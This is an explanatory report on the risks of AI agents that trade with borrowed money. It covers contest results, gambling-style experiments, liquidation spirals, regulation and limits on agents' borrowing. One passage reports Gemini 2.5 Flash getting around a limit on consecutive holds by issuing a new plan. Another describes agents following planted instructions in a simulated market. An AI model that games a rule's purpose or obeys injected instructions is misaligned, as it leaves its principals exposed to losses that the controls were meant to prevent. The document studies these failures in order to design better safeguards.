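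Nof1's prompt helped produce positions this large. In early trials, the models made many small trades and lost their gains to fees, so Nof1 introduced leverage, encouraged fewer and larger positions, and tied position size to each model's stated confidence. Qwen regularly reported the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest, but confidence had no apparent relation to how well they traded. When position size depends on stated confidence, an overconfident model takes on more leverage than a realistic one with the same forecasts.

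The ranking also depended on the day the contest ended. According to Protos, Qwen and DeepSeek had both doubled their money by 27 October. Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained* shows DeepSeek leading on 31 October with $14,764 at 12.9× leverage, followed by Qwen with $13,121 at 16.7×. DeepSeek then lost 29 percent in three days. If its whole account had been exposed at 12.9×, a price move of about 2.2 percent against it would have caused this loss.

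A follow-up contest gives another reason to doubt the ranking. *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, a student project, says eight models again received $10,000 each, this time to trade US stocks. Aigazine reports that shortly after the contest closed on 3 December, the earlier winners, Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek V3.1, were each down to about $5,950. If that is correct, each lost about 40 percent, though the change of market and prompts may have contributed.

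Nof1 also found that a model could follow a rule while defeating its purpose. In one trial, Gemini 2.5 Flash could choose "hold" at most three times in a row. Its reasoning included complaints about the limit, and it then issued a new trading plan, which didn't count as holding, before going back to holding. A trading agent could get around a per-trade cap in a similar way.

### Betting after a loss

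Controlled experiments can hold the prompt and the odds constant, unlike live markets. The slot-machine study by Lee and colleagues found far more bankruptcies when models could choose a new stake each round. The models also bet more aggressively after losing. After one loss, the share of their remaining money that they bet rose by an average of 58 percent when they could choose the stake, and by 10 percent when every bet was $10.

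Part of this increase occurs because a loss leaves the player with less money. A player with $100 that loses a $30 bet and then bets $30 again raises the share of its money at stake from 30 to 43 percent. The measure also counts every reduction as zero, so a player that varied its bets at random would appear to raise them. The share also rose by 28 percent after a win, which suggests that loss-chasing is only part of the explanation.

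Bankruptcies are stronger evidence. In another test with three models, Lee and colleagues compared games in which the model had to bet a fixed amount every round with games in which it could bet any amount up to a cap equal to that fixed bet. When the models could choose their bets, their average bankruptcy rate was 7 to 45 percentage points higher, depending on the cap. GPT-4o-mini, for example, made many moderate bets and kept playing a game that loses money on average.

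The prompt mattered here too. Asking a model to set its own profit target raised the proportion of choices that went to the riskiest gamble from 26–32 percent to 38–42 percent, even though its expected loss was the same as the safest gamble's. The gap in bankruptcies between free and fixed betting narrowed when models were told to maximise expected value, but not when they were told to maximise their final balance, much as Nof1 told its traders to maximise profit.

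Some of the tendency lies in the models themselves. Lee and colleagues compared the internal activity of two small open models before bold bets with their activity before cautious ones. When the researchers added this difference to a model's internal state during play, the model bet a larger share of its money, and when they removed the difference, the share fell.

*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that AI traders in simulated markets tended to sell assets that had gained and keep those that had lost, even after accounting for what the traders expected prices to do. Human investors often do the same. This habit would be costly with leverage, because the losing positions left in a margin account use up equity and bring liquidation closer. The DX futures agents erred somewhat differently, often holding on to a gain until it became a loss.

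An agent may also put more money into a failing investment to justify its first decision. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) tested language models for this behaviour, known as escalation of commitment. Models that decided alone were fairly rational, perhaps more so than people. Models were much more likely to escalate when the experiment added social pressure or a threat to the role they were playing. Some trading systems have several agents debate each decision, which could make them less likely to close a losing leveraged position than a single agent.

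## What happens when many agents borrow against the same assets?

A loan that is safe on its own can fail because of other borrowers' loans. If many AI agents have borrowed against one token, a fall in its price raises all their loan-to-value ratios. Liquidators seize and sell the collateral of the borrowers with the highest ratios, and those sales lower the price again. Loans that survived the first fall can then be liquidated.

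### A spiral in a small pool

Suppose the token trades in a pool that holds 1,000 tokens and $100,000. The price is the dollars divided by the tokens, or $100, and the pool keeps the product of the two amounts fixed at 100 million. If someone sells 50 tokens, the pool then holds 1,050 tokens and, ignoring fees, $95,238. The seller receives $4,762, and the price falls to $90.70.

Two AI agents, A and B, have each posted 60 tokens as collateral with a lending contract that values them at this pool's price. A owes $4,500 and B owes $4,200. If a loan exceeds 80 percent of its collateral's value, a liquidator may repay half the debt, take collateral worth 8 percent more than the repayment, and sell it in the pool.

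| Event | Tokens sold | Price afterwards | A's LTV | B's LTV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | $100.00 | 75% | 70% |
| An outsider sells | 50 | $90.70 | 83% | 77% |
| Liquidation of A | 26.8 | $86.25 | 79% | 81% |
| Liquidation of B | 26.3 | $82.18 | 82% | 76% |
| Second liquidation of A | 14.8 | $80.02 | 76% | 78% |

The liquidators sold 68 tokens, more than the outsider did, and roughly doubled the fall in price. B's loan was safe after the outsider's sale and would have stayed safe if A hadn't borrowed. B couldn't have learned of this risk from its own health factor.

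Other buyers can stop a spiral. If the token still costs $100 elsewhere, traders can buy it cheaply in the pool and resell it there. A lending contract that takes its price from outside the pool, as Aave's does, wouldn't react to a fall in this pool alone. The danger is greatest when the pool is the token's main market, or when prices are falling everywhere at once.

### The crypto liquidations of October 2025

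Cryptocurrency prices fell everywhere at once on 10 October 2025, after the US government announced new tariffs on Chinese imports. *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026), citing the consultancy FTI Consulting, reports that exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of leveraged positions within 24 hours, the most ever in crypto. Traders' losses were smaller, because the figure counts the full size of each position. At an average leverage of 10×, for example, traders would have put up about $1.9 billion of margin for $19 billion of positions.

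*Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) dates the start of the cascade to 20:50 UTC. Within half an hour, the exchange Hyperliquid had turned to auto-deleveraging, a last resort in which an exchange closes profitable positions because the losing traders on the other side can't pay. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) counts $2.05 billion of positions that Hyperliquid closed this way that day in the tokens the paper studied. The closures were concentrated between 21:16 and 21:21. Other large exchanges, including Binance, also used auto-deleveraging, according to press reports cited in *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026).

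Auto-deleveraging can hurt careful traders as well. An agent that had sold futures to hedge its tokens would have been making money on the futures, so the exchange could have closed them and left the tokens unprotected during the crash.

This episode is evidence about leverage rather than about AI agents, but exchanges apply the same liquidation rules whoever controls the account. Agents can also take positions that would be liquidated on such a day. In the Alpha Arena contest nine days later, Claude held positions worth 7.7 times its equity, so a 13 percent fall in their value would have wiped out that equity.

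It would be hard to tell whether agents had contributed to a future cascade. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) notes that Binance no longer publishes records of individual liquidations, so researchers without a commercial data source have to infer forced selling from other figures.

### How the order of a menu changed a market's debt

Agents that share an asset may also share software, which can push them towards the same decision. Victoria Li tested a seemingly trivial case of this in *Shared AI Decision Interfaces and Credit Allocation in a Simulated Lending Market*. In each of 24 simulated markets, 15 borrowers traded in a pool like the one above. Each round, a menu let them "lever up" (borrow), "delever" (repay) or hold.

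Li arranged the markets in 12 pairs with the same starting balances, models and news. In one market of each pair, every borrower saw the actions in the same randomly assigned order. In the other, the borrowers saw a mix of all six possible orders. The table compares the four markets where everyone saw "lever up" first with the four where everyone saw "delever" first.

| Average per market, unless stated | "Lever up" first | "Delever" first |
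|---|---|---|
| Final debt | $11,435 | $7,218 |
| Increase in debt | $5,559 | $1,792 |
| New borrowing, as a share of unused capacity at the start | 142% | 94% |
| Repayment, as a share of the same capacity | 19% | 54% |
| Borrowers owing over 70% of their collateral's value at $100 a token, all four markets | 16 | 2 |
| Lenders' loss if the price fell 30% and stayed there | $630 | $151 |
| Lenders' loss if liquidation sales then lowered the price further | $1,210 | $229 |

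The markets where "lever up" came first ended with 58 percent more debt, and their lenders would have lost about four times as much in a 30 percent fall. Each of these markets finished with more debt than its paired market, and each market where "delever" came first finished with less. If the order had no effect, only 2 of the 8,100 equally likely assignments would have given a result this large.

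Across all 12 pairs, debt grew by almost the same amount on average in the shared-order markets as in the mixed ones, but the shared-order results were twice as spread out. A regulator who looked only at averages could conclude that sharing an interface was harmless.

### Why the borrowing cap didn't undo the effect

The market limited each new loan so that the borrower's debt would not exceed 70 percent of their collateral's value. This blocked many requests to borrow, but no rule required anyone to repay. Li reran the recorded requests with and without the market's rules. With the rules, 41 percent of the difference in borrowing between the two groups remained, as did 93 percent of the difference in repayment. Borrowers who saw "lever up" first sold less collateral to pay down debt, which a cap on new loans does not prevent.

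The cap also valued collateral at the pool's current price, which rises when agents buy on credit. If one agent buys five tokens from the 1,000-token pool, the price rises by about 1 percent, and another agent with ten tokens can borrow about $7 more. These increases add up over many purchases. When Li reran the requests with collateral valued at a fixed $100, none of the 16 heavily indebted borrowers in the table went above 70 percent.

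Losses rose faster than debt because only loans above a certain LTV lose money. For example, if the collateral for a $70 loan falls in value from $100 to $70, it repays only $64.81 of the debt because of the 8 percent bonus, and the lender loses $5.19. After the same fall, a loan of less than $64.81 would be repaid in full, so extra debt adds most to losses when it pushes borrowers above that amount.

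The table's last row adds the spiral, which nearly doubled the loss in the more indebted markets. In a 20 percent fall, lenders would have lost nothing if the price had then held steady, but with the spiral they would have lost an average of about $400 in each "lever up"-first market.

Li calculated these losses by applying each price fall to the final balances, assuming that borrowers would do nothing to protect themselves. No borrower was liquidated during the experiment. Li had planned the test of the order's effect on debt in advance, but chose to analyze the cap and lenders' losses after seeing the results. The market also had only one token and no interest on loans.

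The borrowers ran on small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and small changes to the prompt affected their decisions. In separate tests of single decisions, listing "lever up" first instead of last raised the share of requests to borrow by 29 percentage points with the original prompt and 15 points with a revised one.

### Larger models and shared news

In the appendices, Li reports tests of the larger models Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Qwen 2.5 14B and Gemini 4 Argon. In single decisions without news, Llama and Gemini never traded, so the order of the menu made no difference. Li then ran 24 more markets with these models and added news that moved the token's price in four of the 15 rounds.

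The order still affected debt, but only about a quarter as much as it did for the small models given the same news. Its effect on lenders' losses was too small to distinguish from chance.

The timing of the trades is more worrying. Outside the news rounds, the larger models asked to trade in two of 3,960 decisions, but in the news rounds they asked to trade in 49 to 85 percent of decisions, depending on the model. A better model may ignore the order of a menu and still trade at the same moment as the others, which matters because simultaneous selling feeds a spiral.

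### What regulators and economists fear

In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) warned that widespread use of similar models and data could make markets move together, worsen shortages of buyers and make flash crashes more likely. Firms might not know they shared a weakness, because model providers often don't disclose their training data. A shock could then hit a group of firms "as if it were a single institution". The FSB also acknowledged it had little data on how firms were using AI.

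The warnings have since become more frequent. Insurance Journal (2025) covered an FSB report on herd-like behaviour and a Bank for International Settlements study that urged central banks to improve how they deal with AI. A December 2025 report for the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, examined the same danger. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) cites that report for the concern that firms using similar models may behave more alike and become harder to supervise.

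Similar risk rules can make agents sell at the same time even if their models differ. The FSB cites *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2022), by the economists Jon Danielsson, Robert Macrae and Andreas Uthemann, on how models built to similar risk standards can reinforce market swings. Suppose every agent halves its position when volatility doubles, which is sensible for a single account. An account with $10,000 of equity at 2× leverage holds $20,000 of the asset, so it sells $10,000. If 10,000 such accounts follow the rule on the same day, they sell $100 million, probably while the price is already falling.

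The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has so far responded with advice. Its June consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), proposes 12 non-binding practices for financial firms. The draft also warns of herding in a downturn, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. In October the FSB called for clear triggers that require an agent to seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

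Such triggers make more sense before an agent borrows than during a crash. Hyperliquid's auto-deleveraging took about five minutes, and few people would have approved anything in that time. If many firms chose the same trigger, such as a 10 percent loss, their agents would stop together, including those that might otherwise have bought. The FSB's 2024 report raised a similar concern about firms pulling "kill switches" on their automated systems at the same moment.

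### Would varied agents buy when others sell?

The FSB also gives the opposing argument that markets could become more diverse if AI helps investors build truly customised strategies. Some agents would then buy what others were forced to sell. In the pool example, an agent that spent only $700 on tokens right after A's first liquidation would have kept the price just above B's liquidation level and ended the spiral.

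But that agent would need $700 in cash. An agent that had already borrowed up to its limit against the same token could not borrow more against it after the price fell. Varied agents can therefore stabilise a market only if some of them have little debt, believe the token is worth more than its current price, and act before the next liquidator does.

Ross and colleagues tested how varied the models' decisions are. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and subtracted the part of each trade that could be explained by the gap between the asset's price and its true value. The remainders were correlated across models, which suggests that the models' errors were not independent. The correlation was stronger between more capable models, but models from the same company were not significantly more alike than models from different companies. Ross and colleagues estimate that averaging over even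 an unlimited number of such models would remove only about half of the variance in these remainders.

The link with capability is less certain than it appears from the statistics. Seven models make 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent evidence. Also, a weak model that makes random errors won't correlate with any other model, which could produce part of the trend even if the best models weren't converging.

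The same study offers some support for the optimists. In a simulated market, replacing random traders with AI traders kept the price closer to the asset's true value, because the AI traders bought when it was too cheap and sold when it was too expensive. But when every agent received the same comments claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30 percent too high, pricing errors in a market of only AI traders were five to seven times as large as in a market of only random traders. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the errors arose partly because the agents followed planted instructions. None of the traders borrowed, so none had to sell to repay a loan.

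Using several companies' models may therefore do little to prevent a spiral. In Li's main experiment, each of three model families ran a third of the borrowers, but Llama bought 86 percent of the tokens purchased on credit and Qwen never traded. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026), which simulated wealth management for retail clients, found that mixing AI providers did not reduce market-wide liquidation, but making the automated rules less synchronised did. The simulated clients weren't leveraged institutions, but the finding is consistent with how a spiral works, because the timing of sales matters more than who built the model.

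An exchange could also pay or require some agents to keep buying. *Agentic Trading* points to market-maker obligations, under which designated traders must quote prices continuously. An agent with this duty would need enough cash to keep buying in a crash, so it should have a much lower debt limit than the agents it trades with.

### Limiting the links with the human economy

Google DeepMind researchers suggest containing the damage. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. Its "permeability" is how much it and the human economy can affect each other. The researchers argue that guardrails should be in place beforehand, because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, often too fast for people to supervise in real time. They accept that a useful sandbox can never be fully sealed.

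One such guardrail for credit could be a limit on how much of their internal currency agents can convert into dollars each day. Suppose agents owe one another $10 million worth of this currency but together can convert at most $100,000 of it a day. If many of them default, the others can't pull millions of dollars out of the sandbox at once. The limit makes people outside the sandbox safer, but those who put money into it could still lose most of it.

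Existing lending pools serve both people and AI agents, and their contracts can't distinguish between the two. A limit would be much easier to build into a new market for agents than to add to Aave or Morpho.

An exit limit can also give agents a reason to leave early, because an agent that expects a queue does better to withdraw before the others, even when the loans are sound. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) placed groups of AI agents in simulated bank runs and debt renewals and found that the groups were fragile. It also tested ways for agents to make credible promises not to exit, including one in which the bank or borrower pays them to stay. A sandbox could use such promises for part of its deposits so that fewer agents could join a run.

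## Which margin, collateral and credit limits would bound the losses?

A margin requirement protects a lender only if the lender can sell the position before the equity runs out. For a long position at leverage L with maintenance margin m, liquidation begins once the price has fallen by:

**1 − (1 − 1/L) ÷ (1 − m)**

This formula is the threshold from the earlier margin account, debt divided by 1 − m, written in terms of leverage. It leaves out interest and assumes that the account holds nothing else.

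| Leverage | Maintenance margin | Price fall that triggers liquidation | Price fall that erases the equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 25% | 33.3% | 50% |
| 3× | 25% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| 5× | 10% | 11.1% | 20% |
| 5× | 0.5% | 19.6% | 20% |
| 10× | 0.5% | 9.5% | 10% |

A low maintenance margin lets the trader hold on longer but leaves the lender very little time to sell. At 5× leverage with a 0.5 percent maintenance requirement, once the trader breaches the requirement, the lender must sell the whole position before the price falls another 0.4 percent of its opening level to avoid a loss.

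Sometimes the price skips that range. Suppose an AI agent has $10,000 of equity in a stock that closes normally and opens 30 percent lower the next morning.

| Leverage | Position | Loss | Equity left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | $10,000 | $3,000 | $7,000 |
| 2× | $20,000 | $6,000 | $4,000 |
| 3× | $30,000 | $9,000 | $1,000 |
| 5× | $50,000 | $15,000 | −$5,000 |

If an account starts with $10,000 of equity and its position falls 30 percent before anyone can sell, the outcome depends on its leverage. At 2×, the account has $4,000 of equity in a $14,000 position, or 29 percent, which still meets a 25 percent maintenance requirement. At 5× with a 0.5 percent requirement, liquidation should have started when the position was worth about $40,200, but it can't be sold until it is worth $35,000. The sale leaves $5,000 of debt. The principal owes that amount if the lender has recourse; otherwise, the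 broker or exchange absorbs the loss.

If the value of an account's assets suddenly falls by a fraction g, the account won't owe more than its assets are worth as long as its leverage was below 1/g. That limit is 3.3× for a 30 percent fall and 2× for a 50 percent fall. It works even if nobody can sell during the fall, but only if it applies to leverage just before the fall, which may be much higher than leverage at the time of purchase.

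### US margin rules

The 2× limit on ordinary US stock purchases comes from the Federal Reserve's *Credit by Brokers and Dealers (Regulation T)*, which requires customers to put up 50 percent of the price of most stocks. Brokers enforce the rule. It limits the size of new loans but does little about existing ones, because it lets a broker leave a loan in place however far the customer's equity falls.

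The earlier margin account had fallen to $12,000 of stock and $4,000 of equity, which raised its leverage to 3×, but Regulation T doesn't require the customer to add anything at that point. If the agent then buys another $1,000 of stock on credit, the customer must add $500 within the normal settlement period plus two business days, currently three business days in total. If the customer misses that deadline, the broker must sell enough stock to cover the shortfall, but needn't act if it is $1,000 or less. As written, the rule would let an agent in an account with no spare margin borrow to buy $2,000 of stock a day without forcing a sale, though a broker's own system would normally reject the orders.

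FINRA, the industry body that writes rules for US brokers, sets the requirements for keeping a position open. For ordinary stocks, the customer's equity must stay at or above 25 percent of the stocks' market value, according to CertFuel, a study guide for securities exams. FINRA's *Interpretations of Rule 4210* (2024) also requires $2,000 of equity for most new margin trades. As with Regulation T, a customer whose equity drops below $2,000 only because prices fell doesn't have to add money until they trade again.

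Regulation T adds up all of a day's trades before it tests the account, so an agent can exceed 2× leverage during the day if it sells before the close. FINRA's rules cover this gap. They used to require at least $25,000 of equity from customers who often bought and sold the same stock within a day. FINRA (2026) abolished that minimum and the count of day trades from 4 June 2026, and gave brokers until 20 October 2027 to adopt the replacement. The change matters for AI agents because software can easily make dozens of trades a day in a $3,000 account.

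Under the new rule, a broker works out the largest margin shortfall that a customer's trades caused during the day. Suppose an agent with $10,000 of equity buys $50,000 of stock at 10 a.m. and sells it at 11. The 25 percent requirement is $12,500, so the shortfall is $2,500, and the customer must cover it even though the stock has been sold. A broker that monitors accounts in real time could have refused any purchase above $40,000. But FINRA allows such monitoring without requiring it, so another broker could calculate the shortfall just once, after the close. If the stock had fallen 25 percent in that hour, the agent would have lost $12,500 before that broker calculated the shortfall.

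The penalty for repeated shortfalls is also slow. If a customer makes a practice of not covering shortfalls promptly, and leaves one uncovered for five business days, the broker must block new borrowing and short sales for 90 days or until the customer pays. Shortfalls of up to 5 percent of equity or $1,000, whichever is smaller, don't count toward such a practice. These rules give a person time to correct a mistake, but an agent could make hundreds of trades in those five days.

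A principal may find it hard to separate an agent's margin loan from their own, because Regulation T lets a broker open separate margin accounts for one customer only in a few cases. One of these is when an outside investment adviser manages the account, but it is unclear whether a customer's own AI agent would count as an adviser.

### European leverage caps

The European Union has stricter rules for retail customers who trade contracts for difference (CFDs), which are derivatives that pay the change in an asset's price in cash. The EU's securities regulator capped leverage based on the asset's volatility (ESMA, 2018). Its margin close-out rule also makes the provider start closing positions when the account's funds, including paper gains and losses, fall below half the initial margin. In the table, the customer has used the whole account as margin at the highest leverage allowed.

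| Asset | Maximum leverage | Price fall that triggers the close-out | Price fall that erases the equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major currency pairs | 30× | 1.7% | 3.3% |
| Other currency pairs, gold, major stock indices | 20× | 2.5% | 5% |
| Other commodities and stock indices | 10× | 5% | 10% |
| Individual stocks | 5× | 10% | 20% |
| Cryptocurrencies | 2× | 25% | 50% |

The third rule, negative balance protection, covers price gaps. According to ESMA's *Aggregate liability* (2018), a retail customer can't owe more on these contracts than the funds in the CFD account. In the 30 percent example, a customer with a 5× stock CFD would lose $10,000, and the provider would bear the other $5,000. ESMA adopted this protection partly because of January 2015, when a sudden fall in the euro against the Swiss franc left some retail customers owing very large sums. At 30×, a $10,000 account holds a $300,000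 position. A sudden 15 percent fall would cost $45,000, and without the protection the customer would owe $35,000 beyond the funds in the account.

ESMA's measures were temporary and ended in 2019, but national regulators have made them permanent, mostly without changes. The German regulator BaFin, for example, requires the same close-out and limit on liability. In *On identifying derivatives within the scope of the national product intervention measures* (February 2026), ESMA told firms that perpetual futures are likely to fall under these rules, whatever firms call them. A funding payment or a voluntary insurance fund doesn't exempt a product. An agent trading bitcoin perpetuals for a European retail customer would then be limited to 2× leverage, compared with the 10× that Robinhood planned to offer Americans.

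Negative balance protection would suit AI agents well, because it caps the principal's losses however the agent behaves and however slowly the provider reacts. It also gives the provider a reason to limit leverage, since the provider bears any losses beyond the money in the account. But the protection doesn't cover professional customers, a category that includes many companies and that retail customers can apply to join. It also doesn't apply to ordinary margin loans or blockchain lending pools, and an unlicensed exchange abroad may ignore it.

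### Knight Capital and the missing stop

Margin rules are based on an account's equity, while the SEC's Rule 15c3-5 requires checks on each order before it reaches the market. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), brokers that trade on US stock exchanges must reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a pre-set credit or capital threshold. They must also reject orders with an unreasonable price or size and orders that look like duplicates. The broker must keep exclusive control of the financial checks, so neither an agent nor its principal can switch them off.

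Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed stocks, lacked an effective check of this kind on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how a technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent out Knight's orders but missed the eighth. That server still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Knight had since moved the function that signalled to the program when an order was complete, and had never tested the program after the change. When customers' orders reached the eighth server that morning, the old program sent trades for each one without stopping.

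The server turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in stock it owned and $3.15 billion in stock it had sold short. It lost more than $460 million.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where these positions accumulated, but it hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block an order. It relied on staff to watch a screen that didn't display the limit and lagged behind in heavy trading. Knight's positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so no one could have enforced the limit by hand. Before the market opened, Knight's system had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning the old program, but it hadn't marked them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

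Knight lost about 7 percent of the combined size of its positions. At that rate, a $2 million position would have lost about $140,000, and probably less, because the volume of Knight's orders had moved prices against it. An automatic limit might also have blocked some legitimate trades, since the account held positions from several sources, but it would still have been worth having.

Rule 15c3-5 was already in force at the time. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case the SEC (2013) brought under it. Brokers still get these limits wrong, according to FINRA's *Market Access Rule*. Some set thresholds that make no sense for their business, or have no procedure to ensure that temporary increases end. Others rely on separate systems and don't consider the combined risk.

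No AI model was involved at Knight, but an agent stuck in a loop could produce a similar flood of orders. Rule 15c3-5 would then mainly protect the broker. If the broker sets a customer's threshold at $40,000 of stock and the customer has $10,000 of equity, the agent can lose all the equity without reaching the threshold. A principal who wants to lose no more than $2,000 needs a much lower limit of their own that blocks orders automatically.

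### Limits designed for AI agents

The table compares limits that a principal, lender or exchange could place on an agent's borrowing.

| Limit | Who can enforce it | Loss it bounds | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate margin for each position | The exchange | The loss on one position | Many similar positions, or adding margin to a losing one |
| Discount on collateral | The broker or lending contract | The lender's loss on one loan | A price gap larger than the discount, or a wrong oracle price |
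| Lifetime borrowing cap | The card issuer or lending contract | The total that one agent can ever borrow | A replacement agent with a new cap, or leverage through derivatives |
| Cap across all of a principal's agents | A broker for its own accounts, or the principal for all of them | The principal's total debt | Borrowing somewhere the cap doesn't cover |
| Required debt reduction | The broker, exchange or lending contract | Losses from leverage that rises as prices fall | A price gap, or many accounts selling together |
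| Human approval of new debt | The wallet or lender | Losses on debt the principal didn't want | Careless approval, or a price fall afterwards |
| A stop that closes positions | The broker or exchange | Further losses after a fault | A price gap, a lack of buyers or a software failure |
| Volatility cap | The exchange, or the software that places the agent's orders | The loss on an ordinary bad day | A price gap, or a sudden rise in volatility |

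**Separate margin** for each position, also called isolated margin, is what the DX futures agents used. If a $5,000 position has $1,000 behind it and the price suddenly falls 30 percent, the account loses the $1,000 and the exchange has to cover the other $500. But if an agent with $10,000 opens ten such positions, it has $50,000 of exposure and loses the whole account if the tokens all fall that far together. Separate margin therefore needs to be combined with a cap on total exposure, and the agent shouldn't be able to add margin to a losing position without permission.

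A lender that applies a 40 percent discount, or haircut, to collateral lends at most $6,000 against $10,000 of tokens. If the token price suddenly falls 30 percent, the tokens are worth $7,000, which still covers the loan. With a 20 percent haircut, the loan could be $8,000, and the lender would lose $1,000. The borrower loses $3,000 on the tokens either way.

Riskier collateral needs a larger discount. *Axient* (2026), a proposal for lending on blockchain event markets, simulates three separate pools, each with its own discount and maximum leverage. The simulation isn't based on real market data, so lenders can't use it to decide how large the discounts should be.

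A discount also fails if the oracle price is wrong. If the oracle values $10,000 of tokens at $20,000, a 40 percent discount allows a $12,000 loan, and the borrower can gain $2,000 by abandoning the collateral. The cap in *Shared AI Decision Interfaces and Credit Allocation in a Simulated Lending Market* had a milder form of this weakness, because it used a price that the borrowers' own purchases raised. A lender could reduce the risk by using the lower of the current price and the average price over several hours, though this would also block some safe loans when prices rise.

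**Lifetime caps.** A card with a $500 monthly limit lets an agent borrow $6,000 in a year. A lifetime cap of $2,000 would stop it after four months, even if the principal had forgotten about the agent. But the cap counts money already repaid, so an agent that borrows $60 for each order and repays it every time would hit the cap after 33 orders, although it never owed more than $60. A lifetime cap on losses would suit this agent better. For example, its credit could end once failed orders had cost $300, and a person could then decide whether to restore it.

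### Debts in several places

If ten agents may each borrow $5,000, their principal can owe $50,000. A broker can prevent this in its own accounts by applying one limit to the customer, as Rule 15c3-5 already requires for credit thresholds. Limiting the total debt is much harder when the agents borrow from different lenders.

Suppose an agent deposits $10,000 of ether in a lending pool, borrows $6,000 of stablecoins and uses them as margin on a futures exchange for a $30,000 position in ether, at 5× leverage. The pool's contract shows a loan of 60 percent of the collateral's value. The exchange's records show the $6,000 of margin but not that it was borrowed. In total, the principal has $40,000 of exposure on $10,000 of equity, or 4× leverage.

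If ether suddenly falls 30 percent, the tokens lose $3,000 and the futures lose $9,000. The total loss of $12,000 is $2,000 more than the principal had. If the exchange absorbs the losses beyond its margin, the principal is left with $7,000 of ether and a $6,000 debt, and the pool may liquidate that loan too.

Neither lender can prevent this alone, but the principal could by sending every order and loan through one program that adds up the exposure and rejects anything that would push it over the total limit. This program would have to hold the only keys to the accounts, because an agent with its own keys could bypass it. Some trading software already has a natural place for such a check. *Vibe-Trading* (Wu, Li and Huang, 2026) describes a workspace for research, simulated trading and optional orders through a broker, where agents can act only under explicit authority.

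The program can count only the accounts it has a record of. If the agent can open a new account in its principal's name, or move borrowed tokens to a new wallet, its debts can again exceed the cap. Restricting the agent's permission to open accounts and transfer money is therefore as important as the cap.

### What to do when prices fall

Most limits on new loans don't force a borrower to repay an old one. Suppose an agent with a 2× leverage limit holds $20,000 of tokens and owes $10,000. If the token price falls 25 percent, its tokens are worth $15,000 and its leverage rises to 3×. A debt-reduction rule would make the agent sell $5,000 of tokens and repay that much of its debt, which brings it back to 2×.

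| | No sale | Sale of $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Equity if the price then falls by another third | $0 | $1,667 |
| Equity if the price instead recovers fully | $10,000 | $8,333 |

The rule gives up some of the gain if prices recover in order to lose less if they keep falling. This is usually a good trade for an AI agent, because the lost gain is limited, while a debt with recourse could exceed everything in the account. But an agent that sells whenever leverage passes 2.01× will pay a lot in fees and add to any sell-off. A principal could set a wider band, so that the agent starts selling at 2.5×.

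Human approval works best when the principal approves a dollar limit on debt and an expiry date. Approval for "2× leverage" lets an agent with $10,000 in its account borrow $10,000, and if the account grows to $15,000, the agent can borrow $15,000. With a $10,000 limit on debt, the agent would have to ask again before borrowing more.

Principals also need a way to stop an agent that has already borrowed. Blocking new orders is not enough, because open positions can keep losing money. When Knight's server stopped trading, the firm still had $6.65 billion of positions to close. FINRA's 90-day freeze has the same limitation, since it prevents new debt but leaves existing debt in place. A better stop would cancel unfilled orders, block new ones and then close the leveraged positions. It should close a hedge and the asset it protects together, because closing only one could create a large risk.

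The stop should run at the broker or exchange, where it would still work if the agent's computer failed. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* recommends a single order that opens a position and sets its stop, so that neither can exist without the other. This would have prevented the error that left 24 of 35 positions unprotected. A stop still doesn't guarantee a maximum loss, because in the 30 percent overnight fall it would sell at the opening price.

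*The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026), by the company Hygentra, also separates an agent's behaviour from the system that executes its orders. It examines 2,627 positions held by four trading agents, 483 of them with real orders, and assesses whether the agents kept to their declared risk rules, independently of whether they made money. It documents failures in the execution controls as well. An agent can follow its rules and still leave its principal exposed if the software doesn't carry out the exit.

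Software that screens for dangerous orders is a useful addition to a fixed limit but can't replace one. The DX Research Group tested a small model that read each order after an agent wrote it. When the model could flag 10 percent of orders, it caught 71 of 205 positions that ended in liquidation and missed 134. A method based on ordinary market data caught 57.

### A cap that follows volatility

The DX futures agents used the same leverage in calm and volatile markets. A volatility cap would correct this. One version limits leverage so that a fall of three standard deviations in a day costs no more than 30 percent of equity. If σ is the asset's daily volatility, the cap is:

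**L = 30% ÷ (3 × σ)**

| Daily volatility | Maximum leverage | Position on $10,000 | Loss in a three-standard-deviation fall | Loss in a sudden 30% fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10× | $100,000 | $3,000 | $30,000 |
| 2% | 5× | $50,000 | $3,000 | $15,000 |
| 4% | 2.5× | $25,000 | $3,000 | $7,500 |
| 6% | 1.7× | $16,667 | $3,000 | $5,000 |
| 10% | 1× | $10,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |

If returns followed a normal distribution, a fall this large would happen about once in 740 days. Real markets have extreme days much more often. The last column shows a worse problem. The cap allows the largest positions in the assets whose prices have recently moved least, but the euro's fall against the Swiss franc in 2015 shows that a stable price can move suddenly.

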